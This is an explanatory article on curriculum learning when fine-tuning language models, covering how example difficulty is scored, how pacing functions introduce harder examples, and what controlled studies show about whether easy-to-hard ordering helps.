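# When ordering fine-tuning data from easy to hard helps, does nothing or does harm

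## What an easy-to-hard curriculum is and why it was expected to help

Curriculum learning means training a machine learning model on examples ordered by difficulty, usually easiest first. The name and the idea come from schooling. Ordinary training shuffles the examples regardless of difficulty. Researchers have tried curricula on small grammar-learning networks, on image classifiers and, more recently, when fine-tuning large language models, where the results conflict.

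### Fine-tuning in brief

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before it. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of general text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose, such as improving its mathematics. At each step of either stage, the training program draws a batch of examples, computes the loss (a number that is high when the model does badly on the batch) and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient gives that direction, and the learning rate sets how far the parameters move. A full pass through the data is called an epoch.

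Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good answers. Each example pairs a prompt with an answer, often with the working written out, and each training step makes the model more likely to produce that answer. The example contains the whole solution, however hard the problem is.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model has no answer to copy. It writes its own attempts, an automatic checker marks the results right or wrong, and the update makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Difficulty affects learning more directly here than when the model copies given answers. GRPO, a common RLVR method, scores each attempt at a problem against the average of its group. If the model fails every attempt, they all score the same, and the update has no basis for favoring one over another.

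### The three parts of a curriculum

*When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) defines a curriculum by three things: a difficulty score for each example, a direction (easiest first or hardest first), and a pacing function g(t) that sets how many examples are available at step t. At each step, the program draws its batch at random from the first g(t) examples in the sorted list.

Six arithmetic word problems that take one to six steps to solve can be ranked by difficulty, with the number of steps as the score. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) scored one family of problems this way, with each new step building on the result of an earlier one. In a curriculum, the pacing function might allow only the two easiest problems for the first twelve draws, the four easiest for the next twelve, and all six for the last twelve. An anti-curriculum follows the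 same schedule but starts with the hardest problems. A random curriculum also follows that schedule but adds problems in random order, which controls for the effect of starting with a small pool. Another common design moves through the levels one at a time and never returns to earlier ones.

These designs differ in more than order. The table gives the average number of times that each problem comes up in the 36 draws.

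| Problems | Random order | Growing pool, easy to hard | Growing pool, hard to easy | One pair at a time, easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 steps | 6 | 11 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 and 4 steps | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 and 6 steps | 6 | 2 | 11 | 6 |

The growing pool, the textbook form of a curriculum, therefore also trains the model disproportionately on easy problems. The one-pair-at-a-time version leaves the proportions unchanged, but by the end the model has not seen a one-step problem for 24 draws.

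### Why easy examples first might help

The oldest argument is an analogy with teaching. In *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks*, Hacohen and Weinshall (2019) point out that teachers order concepts so that students can build new ones from those they already know, and that teachers must also set the right pace. The analogy seems especially apt for reasoning problems, since a six-step problem contains shorter ones, and a model that had mastered the single steps might only have to learn to chain them. But this intuition comes from how people learn, so the argument still has to explain why a neural network would also need such an ordering.

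The classic demonstration is Elman's *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993). Elman trained a small recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word and feeds its internal state back in at each step, to predict the next word in an artificial language. The language had singular and plural agreement, several types of verb, and relative clauses, as in "boys who chase dogs see girls". The network failed even on its training data when it was trained on the full language from the start. Elman then split the training into five phases of 10,000 sentences each. The first phase had only simple sentences, the next three had 25%, 50% and 75% complex ones, and the last had only complex ones. With this schedule, the network succeeded on both the training data and new sentences.

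Elman's explanation was that simple sentences show the basic distinctions (noun and verb, singular and plural) without the long-range dependencies that obscure them, and that a network that has encoded those distinctions can reach far fewer wrong solutions. A second experiment supported this. Elman used the full language throughout but cleared the network's memory after every third or fourth word, then lengthened the interval in stages. This worked as well as starting with simple sentences, presumably because a network with such a short memory can learn from little else.

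Later experiments cast doubt on Elman's demonstration. In *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, Rohde and Plaut (1997) ran 240 trials on similar grammars. Starting with simple sentences did not win in any of the main conditions, and it often hurt. They found a significant benefit only in a contrived case, where every sentence was complex and the embedded clauses carried no information about the main ones. With training settings close to Elman's, starting with the full language still did better, with a squared error of 0.088 against 0.107. Their own settings reduced the error to 0.0042. Elman had reported that starting with the full language failed under a variety of settings, so the conflict is not fully resolved, but it looks as if poorly chosen settings rather than a missing curriculum held those networks back.

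*Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) gave the field its name and two more general reasons to expect easy-to-hard ordering to help. One concerns optimisation. The loss of a neural network, viewed as a landscape over the parameters, has many valleys, and gradient steps can settle in a poor one. Continuation methods first minimise a heavily smoothed version of the loss and then gradually restore the detail, in the hope that the broad shape leads towards a good valley. The paper proposed that easy examples provide the smoothed version. In its formal definition, the chance of drawing example z at stage λ is proportional to W(z, λ) · P(z), where P is the full training distribution and W is a weight between 0 and 1. As λ rises from 0 to 1, no weight may fall and the entropy (variety) of the data must grow, until every weight is 1 and training runs on the full distribution.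 A schedule that drops the easy examples once it has moved on to harder ones is therefore not a curriculum by this definition, although many later studies call it one.

Their main test had a network sort images into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The easy set held only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. Over 20 random starts, the best results came from spending the first 128 of up to 256 epochs on the easy set. Because the curriculum network had seen more images than the baseline, they also trained a network on both sets mixed together, and it still did significantly worse than the curriculum network. That control makes this stronger evidence than much of the later work.

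It is less clear that the smoothing argument applies to fine-tuning. The loss on easy examples is not guaranteed to be a smoothed version of the loss on all examples. A later survey, also titled *Curriculum Learning* (2021), warns that starting with an easy subset may instead lead training into a local minimum that is hard to escape when the harder examples are added. Bengio and colleagues also compared the effect of a curriculum to that of pretraining, which likewise starts the optimisation in a good region, so a pretrained language model arguably has that benefit already.

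The other reason is that some examples are hard because they are noisy. They may, for instance, fall on the wrong side of even the best possible decision boundary, and early in training they may do little except interfere with learning. Bengio and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 50 examples and measured 17.1% error with the noisy examples included and 16.3% without them. They also trained a perceptron, a very simple classifier, on 200 examples one at a time, and its final error was lower when the examples were sorted from easy to hard than when they were in random order.

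### Why order might make no difference

The order of examples makes no difference, however, to an ideal learner that keeps all its evidence and weighs it together. Suppose a learner starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis h and multiplies it by the probability of each example under h. The result is prior(h) × p(x₁|h) × p(x₂|h) × … × p(xₙ|h), which is the same whatever order the examples come in. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) distinguishes batch learners, which take in a set of examples whose order is irrelevant, from sequential learners, which take in a sequence. Gradient training is sequential in this sense, even when it uses batches.

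Elman had already identified what makes the difference, which is that after each update an example survives only in the small change it made to the parameters. The network cannot go back to old evidence or switch abruptly to a very different hypothesis. Elman's illustration is exclusive-or, a function of two inputs that is true when exactly one of them is true. A network that doesn't see the case where both inputs are true until late in training typically learns plain "or", which fits the other three cases, and then fails to unlearn it. A learner that could use all four cases at once would not have this problem.

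*The Free-Recipe Limit* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this point to fine-tuning with the example of a student who has two textbooks. The student can reread both until further reading changes nothing, the books never contradict each other, and the student never has to forget one thing to remember another. Under these conditions, the order in which the student reads the books cannot matter.

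A linear model shows how training order can affect the result. Let e be the gap between the current parameters and a setting that solves both skill A and skill B. Training on A until it converges removes the part of the gap that A's examples can reach, leaving e − Ae, where A is a projection. Training on B does the same with a projection B. The end points of "A then B" and "B then A" differ by (BA − AB)e. This difference is zero when the two skills involve entirely separate directions in parameter space, or when one skill's directions all lie within the other's. When the directions partly overlap, a single pass through each skill can leave a difference, but alternating between the skills until nothing changes removes it.

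Real fine-tuning breaks each of these conditions to some degree. It stops after a limited number of steps, its data may contain conflicting answers, and later updates can overwrite earlier ones. The learning rate also usually shrinks towards the end, so the last examples get smaller steps. Any effect of order has to come from departures like these, and whether it favours easy-first order depends on which departure causes it. Random order has a principled justification because, as *Theory of Curriculum Learning, with Convex Loss Functions* (2018) notes, uniform sampling makes the expected gradient at every step equal to the gradient of the whole training loss. A curriculum loses this property in its early stages, so it needs some other benefit to outperform random order.

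### Ordering is not selection

Much of the evidence for curricula comes from changing which examples the model learns from, not their order. The test with 16.3% error, for example, only leaves out the misleading examples, and Bengio and colleagues say that it does not yet involve a curriculum. Wu and colleagues found a subtler case when they scrambled a share of the labels in an image data set. Curricula beat random order by a wide margin, but with 20% and 60% of the labels scrambled, the best pacing functions in effect excluded the noisy data throughout training. Deleting bad data may well be a good idea, but it doesn't require a curriculum, because the remaining examples can be shuffled.

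*The Order Is The Message* (2026) similarly distinguishes its own experiments, which present identical examples in different sequences, from curricula, which also vary which examples the model sees. In the arithmetic example above, the growing pool changes both the sequence and the proportions. If it beat random order, we would still need to train on the 11 : 5 : 2 mixture in shuffled order to find out whether the sequence or the proportions had helped.

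A fair test of a curriculum uses the same examples, in the same proportions, for the same number of updates. Mordig and colleagues fixed the number of gradient updates across all their schedules for this reason. Each condition also needs equal tuning effort and its own learning rate. Hacohen and Weinshall explain that a small early pool acts like a higher learning rate, so a curriculum can appear to win merely because the baseline's learning rate was too low. Trying 180 pacing functions and reporting only the best can also produce an apparent gain by chance. When Wu and colleagues gave random order the same number of tries, the apparent advantage of their curricula on clean data with ordinary training time was no longer significant.

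Even with these precautions, results vary. A curriculum sometimes helps, most plausibly when training is short or the data are noisy. In many careful comparisons it makes no detectable difference. Sometimes the model learns the hard material but forgets the easier skills it trained on first. In RLVR, performance can collapse on the hard tasks that the easy ones were meant to prepare the model for. A model can also learn to rely on a surface feature that predicts the right answer in the easy examples but fails on later ones, just as "or" gives the same answers as exclusive-or except when both inputs are true.

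## How difficulty is scored and what the scores confuse with it

Researchers can't measure an example's difficulty directly, so they use proxies such as the length of a text or a model's loss on it. Toborek, Seiffarth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 curriculum strategies from 90 papers in *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP* and concluded that the strategies define difficulty so differently that their results are hard to compare. Each proxy also tracks something besides difficulty, so a curriculum based on it sorts examples by that other property too.

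### Scores of the problem

Length is the difficulty score that takes the least computation. *Teaching According to Talents! Instruction Tuning LLMs with Competence-Aware Curriculum Learning* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) counts the tokens (the word pieces a model reads) in the instruction and answer together. It isn't obvious whether short or long examples are easier. *Development and Comparison of Scoring Functions in Curriculum Learning* (Kesgin and Amasyali, 2022) tries both short-to-long and long-to-short orders, because a long sentence has more parts to understand but also gives more clues to its meaning.

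The number of reasoning steps is closer to what makes a problem hard. In synthetic data, the program that writes the problem also builds the solution, so it can record the number of steps. For ordinary problems, the steps have to be counted separately. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model, about nine times the size of the largest model they trained. The count also depends on the solution chosen. Mordig and colleagues note that one of their problem types takes a single step if adding several numbers counts as one inference, but many steps if each addition counts as its own.

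Jia and colleagues had the same large model rate symbol complexity from 1 (basic arithmetic) to 5 (integrals, limits, set theory). The rating largely measures topic, since a routine integral scores higher than a very hard counting puzzle.

Human scores of difficulty include school grade and expert ratings, which are free if the dataset includes them and expensive otherwise. School grade depends partly on when a subject is taught. Annotator disagreement is another human score, measured by the entropy −Σ qₖ log qₖ, where qₖ is the share of annotators who chose label k. It requires several annotators per example, and it can be high because a question is ambiguous rather than hard.

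### Scores of the model's response

In the table, Pₜ is the probability the model gives to token t of a T-token answer, and p is the share of K sampled answers that are correct.

| Score | Formula | Cost per example | What else it tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | −Σ log Pₜ | One pass over the given answer | Answer length, wrong labels, style |
| Perplexity | exp(−(1/T) Σ log Pₜ) | One pass over the given answer | Wrong labels, style |
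| Top-two gap | Average over tokens of log P(first choice) − log P(second choice) | One or more generated answers | Overconfidence, choice of wording |
| Entropy | −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ over the leading candidates for each token | One or more generated answers | Choice of wording; answer length if summed |
| Pass rate | p = correct answers / K | K generated answers and a checker | Sampling luck, guessing, wrong labels |
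| Variance | p(1 − p) | K generated answers and a checker | The same as pass rate |

Li and colleagues use this form of the loss, which is summed over tokens and so partly measures length. An answer of 10 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a loss of 6.9. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a loss of 10.5, even though each token was easier to predict. Perplexity is based on the average loss per token, so it reverses the ranking, with 2.0 for the short answer and 1.1 for the long one.

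It also matters whose answer the model is scoring. Jia and colleagues computed perplexity on text the model had generated itself, which measures how predictable the model finds its own wording, whether the answer is right or wrong. The gap and the entropy don't measure correctness either, so a confident mistake looks easy on all three. The gap and the entropy measure whether the model has several plausible ways to continue, which may be because it doesn't know the next step or because "so" and "thus" would do equally well. A high gap or pass rate means an easy example, so an easy-to-hard order has to start with the highest values. Jia and colleagues call the order that starts with large gaps "reverse", though by this reading it begins with the easiest examples.

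The variance p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of attempts in which the model solves a problem, peaks at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends, so it does not really measure difficulty. A problem the model solves 10% of the time and one it solves 90% of the time both score 0.09. Sorting from low to high puts the problems the model always solves next to those it never solves.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, pools the results of many test-takers, here models. It assumes that a model of ability θ solves a problem of difficulty β with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)), and it estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. The probability is 50% when θ equals β and 27% when β is one unit above θ. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024) adds a term for lucky guesses. The method takes little compute only if someone has already published the answers of many models.

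Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Complexity*, score difficulty by how much reasoning a model needs. They cut off the model's written reasoning at budgets from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, make it answer from what it has written so far, and plot accuracy against the logarithm of the budget. The score is 1 minus the area under that curve, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Computing the score requires one long piece of reasoning per problem and an extra answer at every budget.

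### Four problems in three orders

The last column of this table is invented. It assumes a small model that is good at word problems and bad at long multiplication.

| Problem | Words and symbols | Steps | Correct out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication: What is 4,817 × 396 − 58? | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Divisibility: How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5? | 14 | 5 | 12 |
| Apples: Ann has 3 apples. She gets 2 more, eats 1, doubles what is left and gives away 4. How many remain? | 21 | 4 | 19 |
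| Market: On a cold bright morning in March, Tom walks with his sister to the old harbour market, where he buys 6 pears and 5 plums. How many fruits does he buy? | 31 | 1 | 20 |

From easiest to hardest, the orders are:

- by length: multiplication, divisibility, apples, market
- by steps: market, multiplication, apples, divisibility
- by pass rate: market, apples, divisibility, multiplication

Ordering by length exactly reverses the order by pass rate, so a curriculum based on one score would be an anti-curriculum by the other. Scores rarely disagree this completely on real data. On Mordig and colleagues' arithmetic problems, an untrained one-billion-parameter Llama model solved 95% of the one-step problems and 5% of the ten-step ones, so number of steps and pass rate broadly agreed. But it solved 16% of the six-step problems and 27% of the seven-step ones. That reversal may be sampling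 noise, but a curriculum that used the measured pass rates would still have put the seven-step problems before the six-step ones.

### Sorting by topic and format

*Reasoning Steps as Curriculum* (2025) objects to using length as a measure of difficulty because redundant phrasing inflates it, and because it varies with the subject and with how a model splits text into tokens. Length also depends on the form of the answer. Wu, Yuan and colleagues gave five models twelve classic computing tasks and compared the length of their output with the tasks' worst-case complexity in theory. The rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) was between 0.01 and 0.21. Worst-case complexity is a poor guide to how hard a typical case is, so some of the mismatch may not be due to length. But sorting a list does show a problem with length, since it is easy in theory and took many tokens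 only because the answer is itself a long list.

This becomes a practical problem when a dataset mixes several kinds of material, as fine-tuning data often do. Li and colleagues combined school mathematics, programming tasks and chat transcripts. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of arithmetic problems and chats, and 90% of the arithmetic problems fall in the shorter half. If the data are shuffled, a batch of 32 has about 16 of each. If they are sorted by length, batches in the first half of training have about 29 arithmetic problems and 3 chats, and batches in the second half have the reverse. The expected gradient in the first half is then 0.9 × (arithmetic gradient) + 0.1 × (chat gradient), whereas shuffled data would give each a weight of 0.5. The model therefore trains mostly on arithmetic and then mostly on chats, so if it ends up better or worse than it would after random order,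 the difference may have nothing to do with difficulty.

Symbol complexity also sorts by branch of mathematics, and loss can sort by data source, because each source has its own style. Toborek, Seiffarth and colleagues found that some strategies count noisy or out-of-domain text as "hard", which mixes ordering with data cleaning. A partial remedy is to sort within each topic and keep the topics in fixed proportions in every batch. Kesgin and Amasyali did this with classes rather than topics in their classification data.

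### Wrong labels, unfamiliar style and lucky samples

An easy problem with a wrong recorded answer looks very hard. If a model gives the recorded answer a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6. A hard but correctly labelled problem has a loss of only 1.2 if the model gives the right answer a probability of 30%. The mislabelled problem therefore goes to the end of the curriculum, among the examples meant to teach the most advanced material. Pass rate has the same flaw, because a model that keeps giving the true answer will score zero.

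Unfamiliar style is harder to detect. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on the solutions supplied with MATH, a set of competition problems, made every model worse than it was without training. They replaced many of the solutions with correct ones written by Qwen and Llama models. The problems were the same, so the trouble evidently lay in how the original solutions were written. A loss computed on those solutions would have mixed the difficulty of the problems with the unfamiliarity of the writing.

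A low loss can also mislead if the scoring model has already trained on the example. Wu and colleagues found that after 180 epochs the training loss of one image network no longer correlated with their other scores, presumably because the network had memorised the data. Kesgin and Amasyali avoid this by splitting the data in two, training a model on each half and using it to score the other half. This requires two extra training runs before the curriculum starts.

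Pass rate also depends on luck. A pass rate p estimated from K samples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/K), which for p = 0.5 is 0.25 with 4 samples and 0.11 with 20. If a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 50% of the time, four samples of each rank them correctly only about 60% of the time, reverse them about one time in six, and otherwise tie. With 20 samples of each, the order is right just under 90% of the time. Sorting problems into broad bands takes less precision than ranking them individually, and *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (2025) reports that its estimates stayed accurate when it used only some of its samples. More samples don't help much if the scoring model is too weak, because it fails nearly every problem and most of the dataset ties at zero.

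### Human difficulty and model difficulty

Kordi and colleagues made the largest comparison of the two. They collected published right-or-wrong results for between 4,354 and 5,870 models on each of six benchmarks, used the item response formula to estimate every question's difficulty, and divided each benchmark into ten equal bins. The ranking barely changed when they used only a quarter of the models (its rank correlation with the full ranking was at least 0.998), and newer models not used in the ranking also did worse on the harder bins. They also tried versions of the formula with more parameters, but one of these gave middling difficulty scores to questions that no model could answer.

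Human measures matched this ranking poorly and inconsistently. The number of reasoning steps correlated with it at 0.49 in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but at −0.08 in MATH. Answer length correlated at 0.56 in MATH but at −0.28 in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge. One third-grade science question ranked in the hardest tenth of its benchmark. It asked what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both got it wrong but correctly answered a college question about classifying an enzyme, which was in the easiest tenth. Label errors don't explain the pattern, at least in GSM8K, where the authors found that five labels in the hardest bin, less than 4%, were wrong.

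For the MATH result, Kordi and colleagues used only the hardest of the dataset's five levels, and a narrow range of difficulty tends to weaken any correlation. In the paper on adaptive curricula, a model's success rate fell as the official MATH level rose. Human labels therefore seem somewhat useful for separating broad levels of difficulty, but much less useful for ordering problems within a level.

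Asking a language model to judge difficulty takes less computing power, but it isn't obviously more accurate. In the same paper, GPT-4o's difficulty ratings correlated at −0.32 with another model's success rate. Higher ratings went with lower success, as they should, but the ratings accounted for only about a tenth of the variation. The authors still consider them practical when computing power is short. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), the more capable models classified almost all the hard exam items as easy or medium.

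Kordi and colleagues also tested how well training at one difficulty level transfers to others. They fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one of the ten difficulty bins at a time and tested them on the other nine. Gains were largest in neighbouring bins and shrank with distance, sometimes until the model did worse than before training. After training on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did well on nearby easy bins but poorly from about the middle of the scale upwards. On BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, models trained on the hardest questions got worse at the easy ones. On GSM8K, training transferred moderately well between difficulty levels for the Qwen models but mostly did not for the Llama models.

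If this is typical, easy examples prepare a model mainly for slightly harder ones, and a curriculum with a few widely spaced stages loses most of the benefit. But the evidence is fairly thin. A bin held about 1,200 questions in MMLU-Pro but only about 76 in MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles, and every run used the same random seed. No model trained on several bins in sequence, so the experiment doesn't test a curriculum directly.

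### Comparing scores with each other

Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage (2026), in *Four Quadrants of Difficulty*, tested whether text scores that take little compute match how hard examples are for models to learn. They used SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned three small language models with ten random seeds each and tracked 3,647 examples through training. Length, word rarity, readability and perplexity all had correlations between −0.05 and 0.05 with the models' loss and confidence. A regression on all the text features explained less than 10% of the variation. Annotator disagreement had a stronger correlation, 0.24, with average loss. This is one dataset of short sentences, where length can have little effect. But if a curriculum based on length improves results on similar data, the reason is probably not that it puts the hard examples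 last.

Kesgin and Amasyali compared scores by the accuracy they led to. On four text classification datasets they found no significant difference between them.

*Does the Definition of Difficulty Matter?* (Rampp, Milling and colleagues, 2024), the most thorough comparison, computed six model-based difficulty scores for 50,000 small photographs and 13,962 sound recordings of places such as parks and stations. Changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and the order of its training data, noticeably changed the rankings, so much of an example's apparent difficulty in a single training run is due to chance. The average rank correlation between seeds ranged from 0.41 to 0.82 depending on the score and the dataset, and the least stable score was the loss of a single trained network.

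Averaging the scores of several runs made the rankings more stable but required more training. But stability alone doesn't make a score good. One of the more stable scores gave the 50,000 photographs only 20 different values, and the authors broke ties by position in the dataset, so two rankings could agree just because they shared ties. After training, more stable rankings went with higher accuracy on the photographs (a correlation of 0.76) but not on the recordings (−0.05).

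Rampp and colleagues then ran 480 experiments with growing pools of data. Easy-to-hard order generally beat hard-to-easy order, with random curricula in between, so the scores did capture something real. But curricula did not generally beat ordinary shuffled training. On the photographs, the best curriculum reached 84.4% and the best ordinary run 83.9%. On the recordings, they reached 57.7% and 58.3%. The curriculum figures are also the best of many configurations, which biases them upward.

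Results on different tasks are also harder to compare when each task has its own difficulty score. Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, measure difficulty by the number of blank cells for Sudoku, a GPT model's pass rate for programming and the number of reasoning steps for mathematics. If a curriculum works on one of these tasks and fails on another, the cause could be the task or the score.

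### Why scores go out of date

A pass rate or a loss describes one model at one point in training. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) defines the difficulty of problem x at time t as dₜ(x) = 1 − pₜ(x), where pₜ(x) is the probability that the model solves x at that point. Most curricula compute the score once, before training, and keep the order fixed.

The order of difficulty can change during training if the model improves faster on some problems than on others, and a curriculum makes improvement uneven on purpose. Suppose the model in the example above learns long multiplication early and now solves the multiplication problem 18 times out of 20, while the divisibility problem stays at 12. Multiplication is no longer the hardest problem, but the old order still puts it last, when the model has little left to learn from it. Scores such as length and number of steps have the same problem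 even though they never change, because the same length or number of steps implies a different difficulty for the model as it learns.

The alternative is to keep rescoring the data during training. Li and colleagues sort the data into four lists, each by a different score. At each step they train on whichever list's next batch has the lowest perplexity, and they re-sort the two lists whose scores depend on the current model. Rescoring by loss takes one pass over the data, but rescoring by pass rate takes much more compute. Jia and colleagues used 20 answers to each of 20,000 problems, and at that scale every update would require another 400,000 answers. Rescoring also makes the results harder to interpret. Toborek, Seiffarth and colleagues point out that when the measured difficulty of the batches changes under an updated score, the cause may be that the schedule has moved on to different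 examples or that the model has improved.

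## How fast harder examples are introduced

Sorting the data determines the order of the examples. The pacing function, as Hacohen and Weinshall called it, determines how soon the harder ones are introduced and how much extra training the model gets on the easy ones.

### The sort-and-pace algorithm

The textbook curriculum scores and sorts the examples once. At each step t, up to the final step T, it draws a random batch from a pool of the g(t) easiest examples and updates the model. In classification tasks, it helps to keep the classes balanced within the pool, since the easiest class could otherwise fill it.

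Two numbers, a and b, describe most pacing functions. The first pool contains a fraction b of the data, and a is the fraction of training that passes before the pool holds all the data. With 1,000 examples, 5,000 steps, b = 0.2 and a = 0.8, training starts on the easiest 200 examples and reaches the full set at step 4,000. If a = 0 or b = 1, training uses ordinary random order. If a is well above 1, training usually ends before the hardest examples enter the pool.

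The function's family determines the path between the start and end of the ramp. In the table, u = t/(aT) is the fraction of the ramp completed, and the last two columns assume b = 0.2. The formulas follow the list in *When Do Curricula Work in Federated Learning?* (2022), with a misprint corrected.

| Family | Share of the data in the pool | At u = 0.5 | At u = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | b until u = 1, then everything | 20% | 20% |
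| Exponential | b + (1 − b)(e^(10u) − 1)/(e^10 − 1) | 21% | 49% |
| Quadratic | b + (1 − b)u² | 40% | 85% |
| Linear | b + (1 − b)u | 60% | 92% |
| Root | b + (1 − b)√u | 77% | 96% |

Names for pacing schedules vary between papers. Hacohen and Weinshall's "exponential" pacing multiplies the size of the training pool by a fixed factor at regular intervals, for example from 10% of the data to 20%, 40%, 80% and then 100%. Some RLVR curricula use Gaussian or cosine schedules, which gradually shift the chance of drawing each difficulty level.

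### How much the pace changes the mixture

Suppose there are 1,000 examples and five stages of 1,000 draws each, and each stage adds the next 200 examples to the pool, from easiest to hardest. In the first stage, the program draws each of the 200 easiest examples 5 times on average. This average falls to 2.5, 1.67, 1.25 and 1 in the later stages as the pool grows. The 200 easiest examples are in the pool for all five stages, while the 200 hardest are there only for the last.

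| Fifth of the data | Enters in stage | Draws per example | Share of all draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 1 | 11.4 | 46% |
| Second | 2 | 6.4 | 26% |
| Third | 3 | 3.9 | 16% |
| Fourth | 4 | 2.25 | 9% |
| Hardest | 5 | 1 | 4% |

Under random order, every example would come up 5 times on average. If the program draws with replacement, the counts vary by chance, and about 37% of the hardest examples never come up, compared with less than 1% under random order.

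How often the hardest examples are drawn depends only on a. They enter after a fraction a of training and then have the same chance of being drawn as under random order, so they get 1 − a times as many draws overall. The pacing family determines how the draws they lose are distributed among easier examples. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the hardest examples get a fifth of their usual draws, while the easiest get 1.4 times their usual number with root pacing, 1.8 with linear, 2.4 with quadratic, 3.6 with exponential and 4.2 with step.

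Platanios, Stretcu and colleagues (2019), in *Competence-based Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, designed a root function for this problem. As the pool grows, each new example is sampled less often, so the model needs more time with it before the next ones are added. They therefore added examples at a rate inversely proportional to the size of the pool. If c is the share of the data in the pool and t is the training step, then dc/dt = P/c for some constant P. The solution is c(t) = √(c₀² + (1 − c₀²)t/R), where c₀ is the starting share and R is the length of the ramp in steps.

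"Competence-based Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation" started training on the easiest 1% of the data and gradually added harder examples. With that starting point, adding examples at a constant rate (linear pacing) means the easiest ones are drawn about 4.7 times as often as usual until the full dataset is in use. Square-root pacing, which adds examples quickly at first and then more slowly, reduces this to about 2 times. The paper's translation models gained up to 2.2 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, and training time fell by up to 70%. But on the two smaller datasets, its Transformer models (the design behind current language models) were trained without a learning-rate schedule, so a better-tuned baseline might have narrowed the gap.

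The choice of pacing family, such as linear or square-root, seems to matter little unless it keeps the hard examples out for very long. Hacohen and Weinshall got similar results from all three of their pacing functions. In *Bridging Pre-trained Models and Downstream Tasks for Source Code Understanding* (2021), which fine-tuned a pretrained model of program code, linear and step pacing did about as well as square-root pacing, and a geometric progression did worse. *SurgPace* (2026) compared pacing families for a model that answers questions about surgical images. Averaged over ten metrics, linear pacing scored 0.6585, root pacing 0.6529, and giving every example equal weight throughout 0.6541. Differences this small are weak evidence for any of the three.

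Repetition alone can make a large difference in SFT. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fixed the number of updates at 51,200 and varied how many distinct examples the model saw. A seven-billion-parameter Olmo model averaged 39% on three hard reasoning benchmarks after 32 passes through 1,600 examples, but 17% after one pass through 51,200. This was partly because the single-pass models finished only 24% of their answers before hitting the length limit, while the 32-pass models finished about 89%. The subsets were random, so difficulty didn't cause the gap. Training on a growing pool also repeats a small subset early on, so in a short fine-tuning run it might beat random order even if the difficulty score were meaningless.

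A random curriculum controls for this because it repeats examples the same amount. It doesn't control for the shift towards easy examples, because the examples it repeats most vary in difficulty. If an easy-to-hard curriculum beats a random one, the cause could be the order or the extra training on easy examples. Separating the two requires the control described earlier, which trains on the curriculum's mixture in shuffled order.

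### The evidence from image classifiers

In their main experiment, Hacohen and Weinshall trained a fairly small network on 3,000 images to distinguish five kinds of small mammal. They took the difficulty scores from a larger network trained on other images, and they repeated the experiment 50 times. With the easy-to-hard curriculum, the network learned faster and ended with higher accuracy. Adding examples in random order only matched ordinary training, so the gain depended on the difficulty scores and not just on gradually enlarging the training set. Single-step pacing, which uses the easiest examples for a while and then all of them, worked about as well as more gradual schedules, so most of the benefit seems to come at the start of training. The gain was smaller with a larger network, though still significant.

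Wu and colleagues ran a much bigger test, training over 25,000 models on four image datasets. They scored each image's difficulty by how often networks that had not trained on it classified it correctly. They combined six families of pacing functions with six values of a and five values of b, and tried each of the 180 resulting functions in easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and random order, with three seeds. The main runs trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, for 35,200 steps, or about 100 passes through the data.

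To give random order as many tries as the curricula, the researchers also trained 540 networks in the ordinary way, split them into 180 groups of three and took the group with the best average. No curriculum significantly beat that group, although many beat the average of all 540 runs. Whether the order ran from easy to hard or hard to easy also made no difference. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a random curriculum had the best average.

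Curricula still had no advantage at 17,600 steps, but easy-to-hard order beat random order at 1,760 steps (about five passes through the data), and by a wider margin at 352 steps (one pass). Hard-to-easy order did not help. At 352 steps the random curriculum also beat ordinary training, so the growing pool accounts for part of the gain. Many of the best pacing functions at this length started with a small pool and kept it small for most of the run, so they repeated some images many times, while ordinary training showed each image once, much as in Kopiczko and colleagues' comparison.

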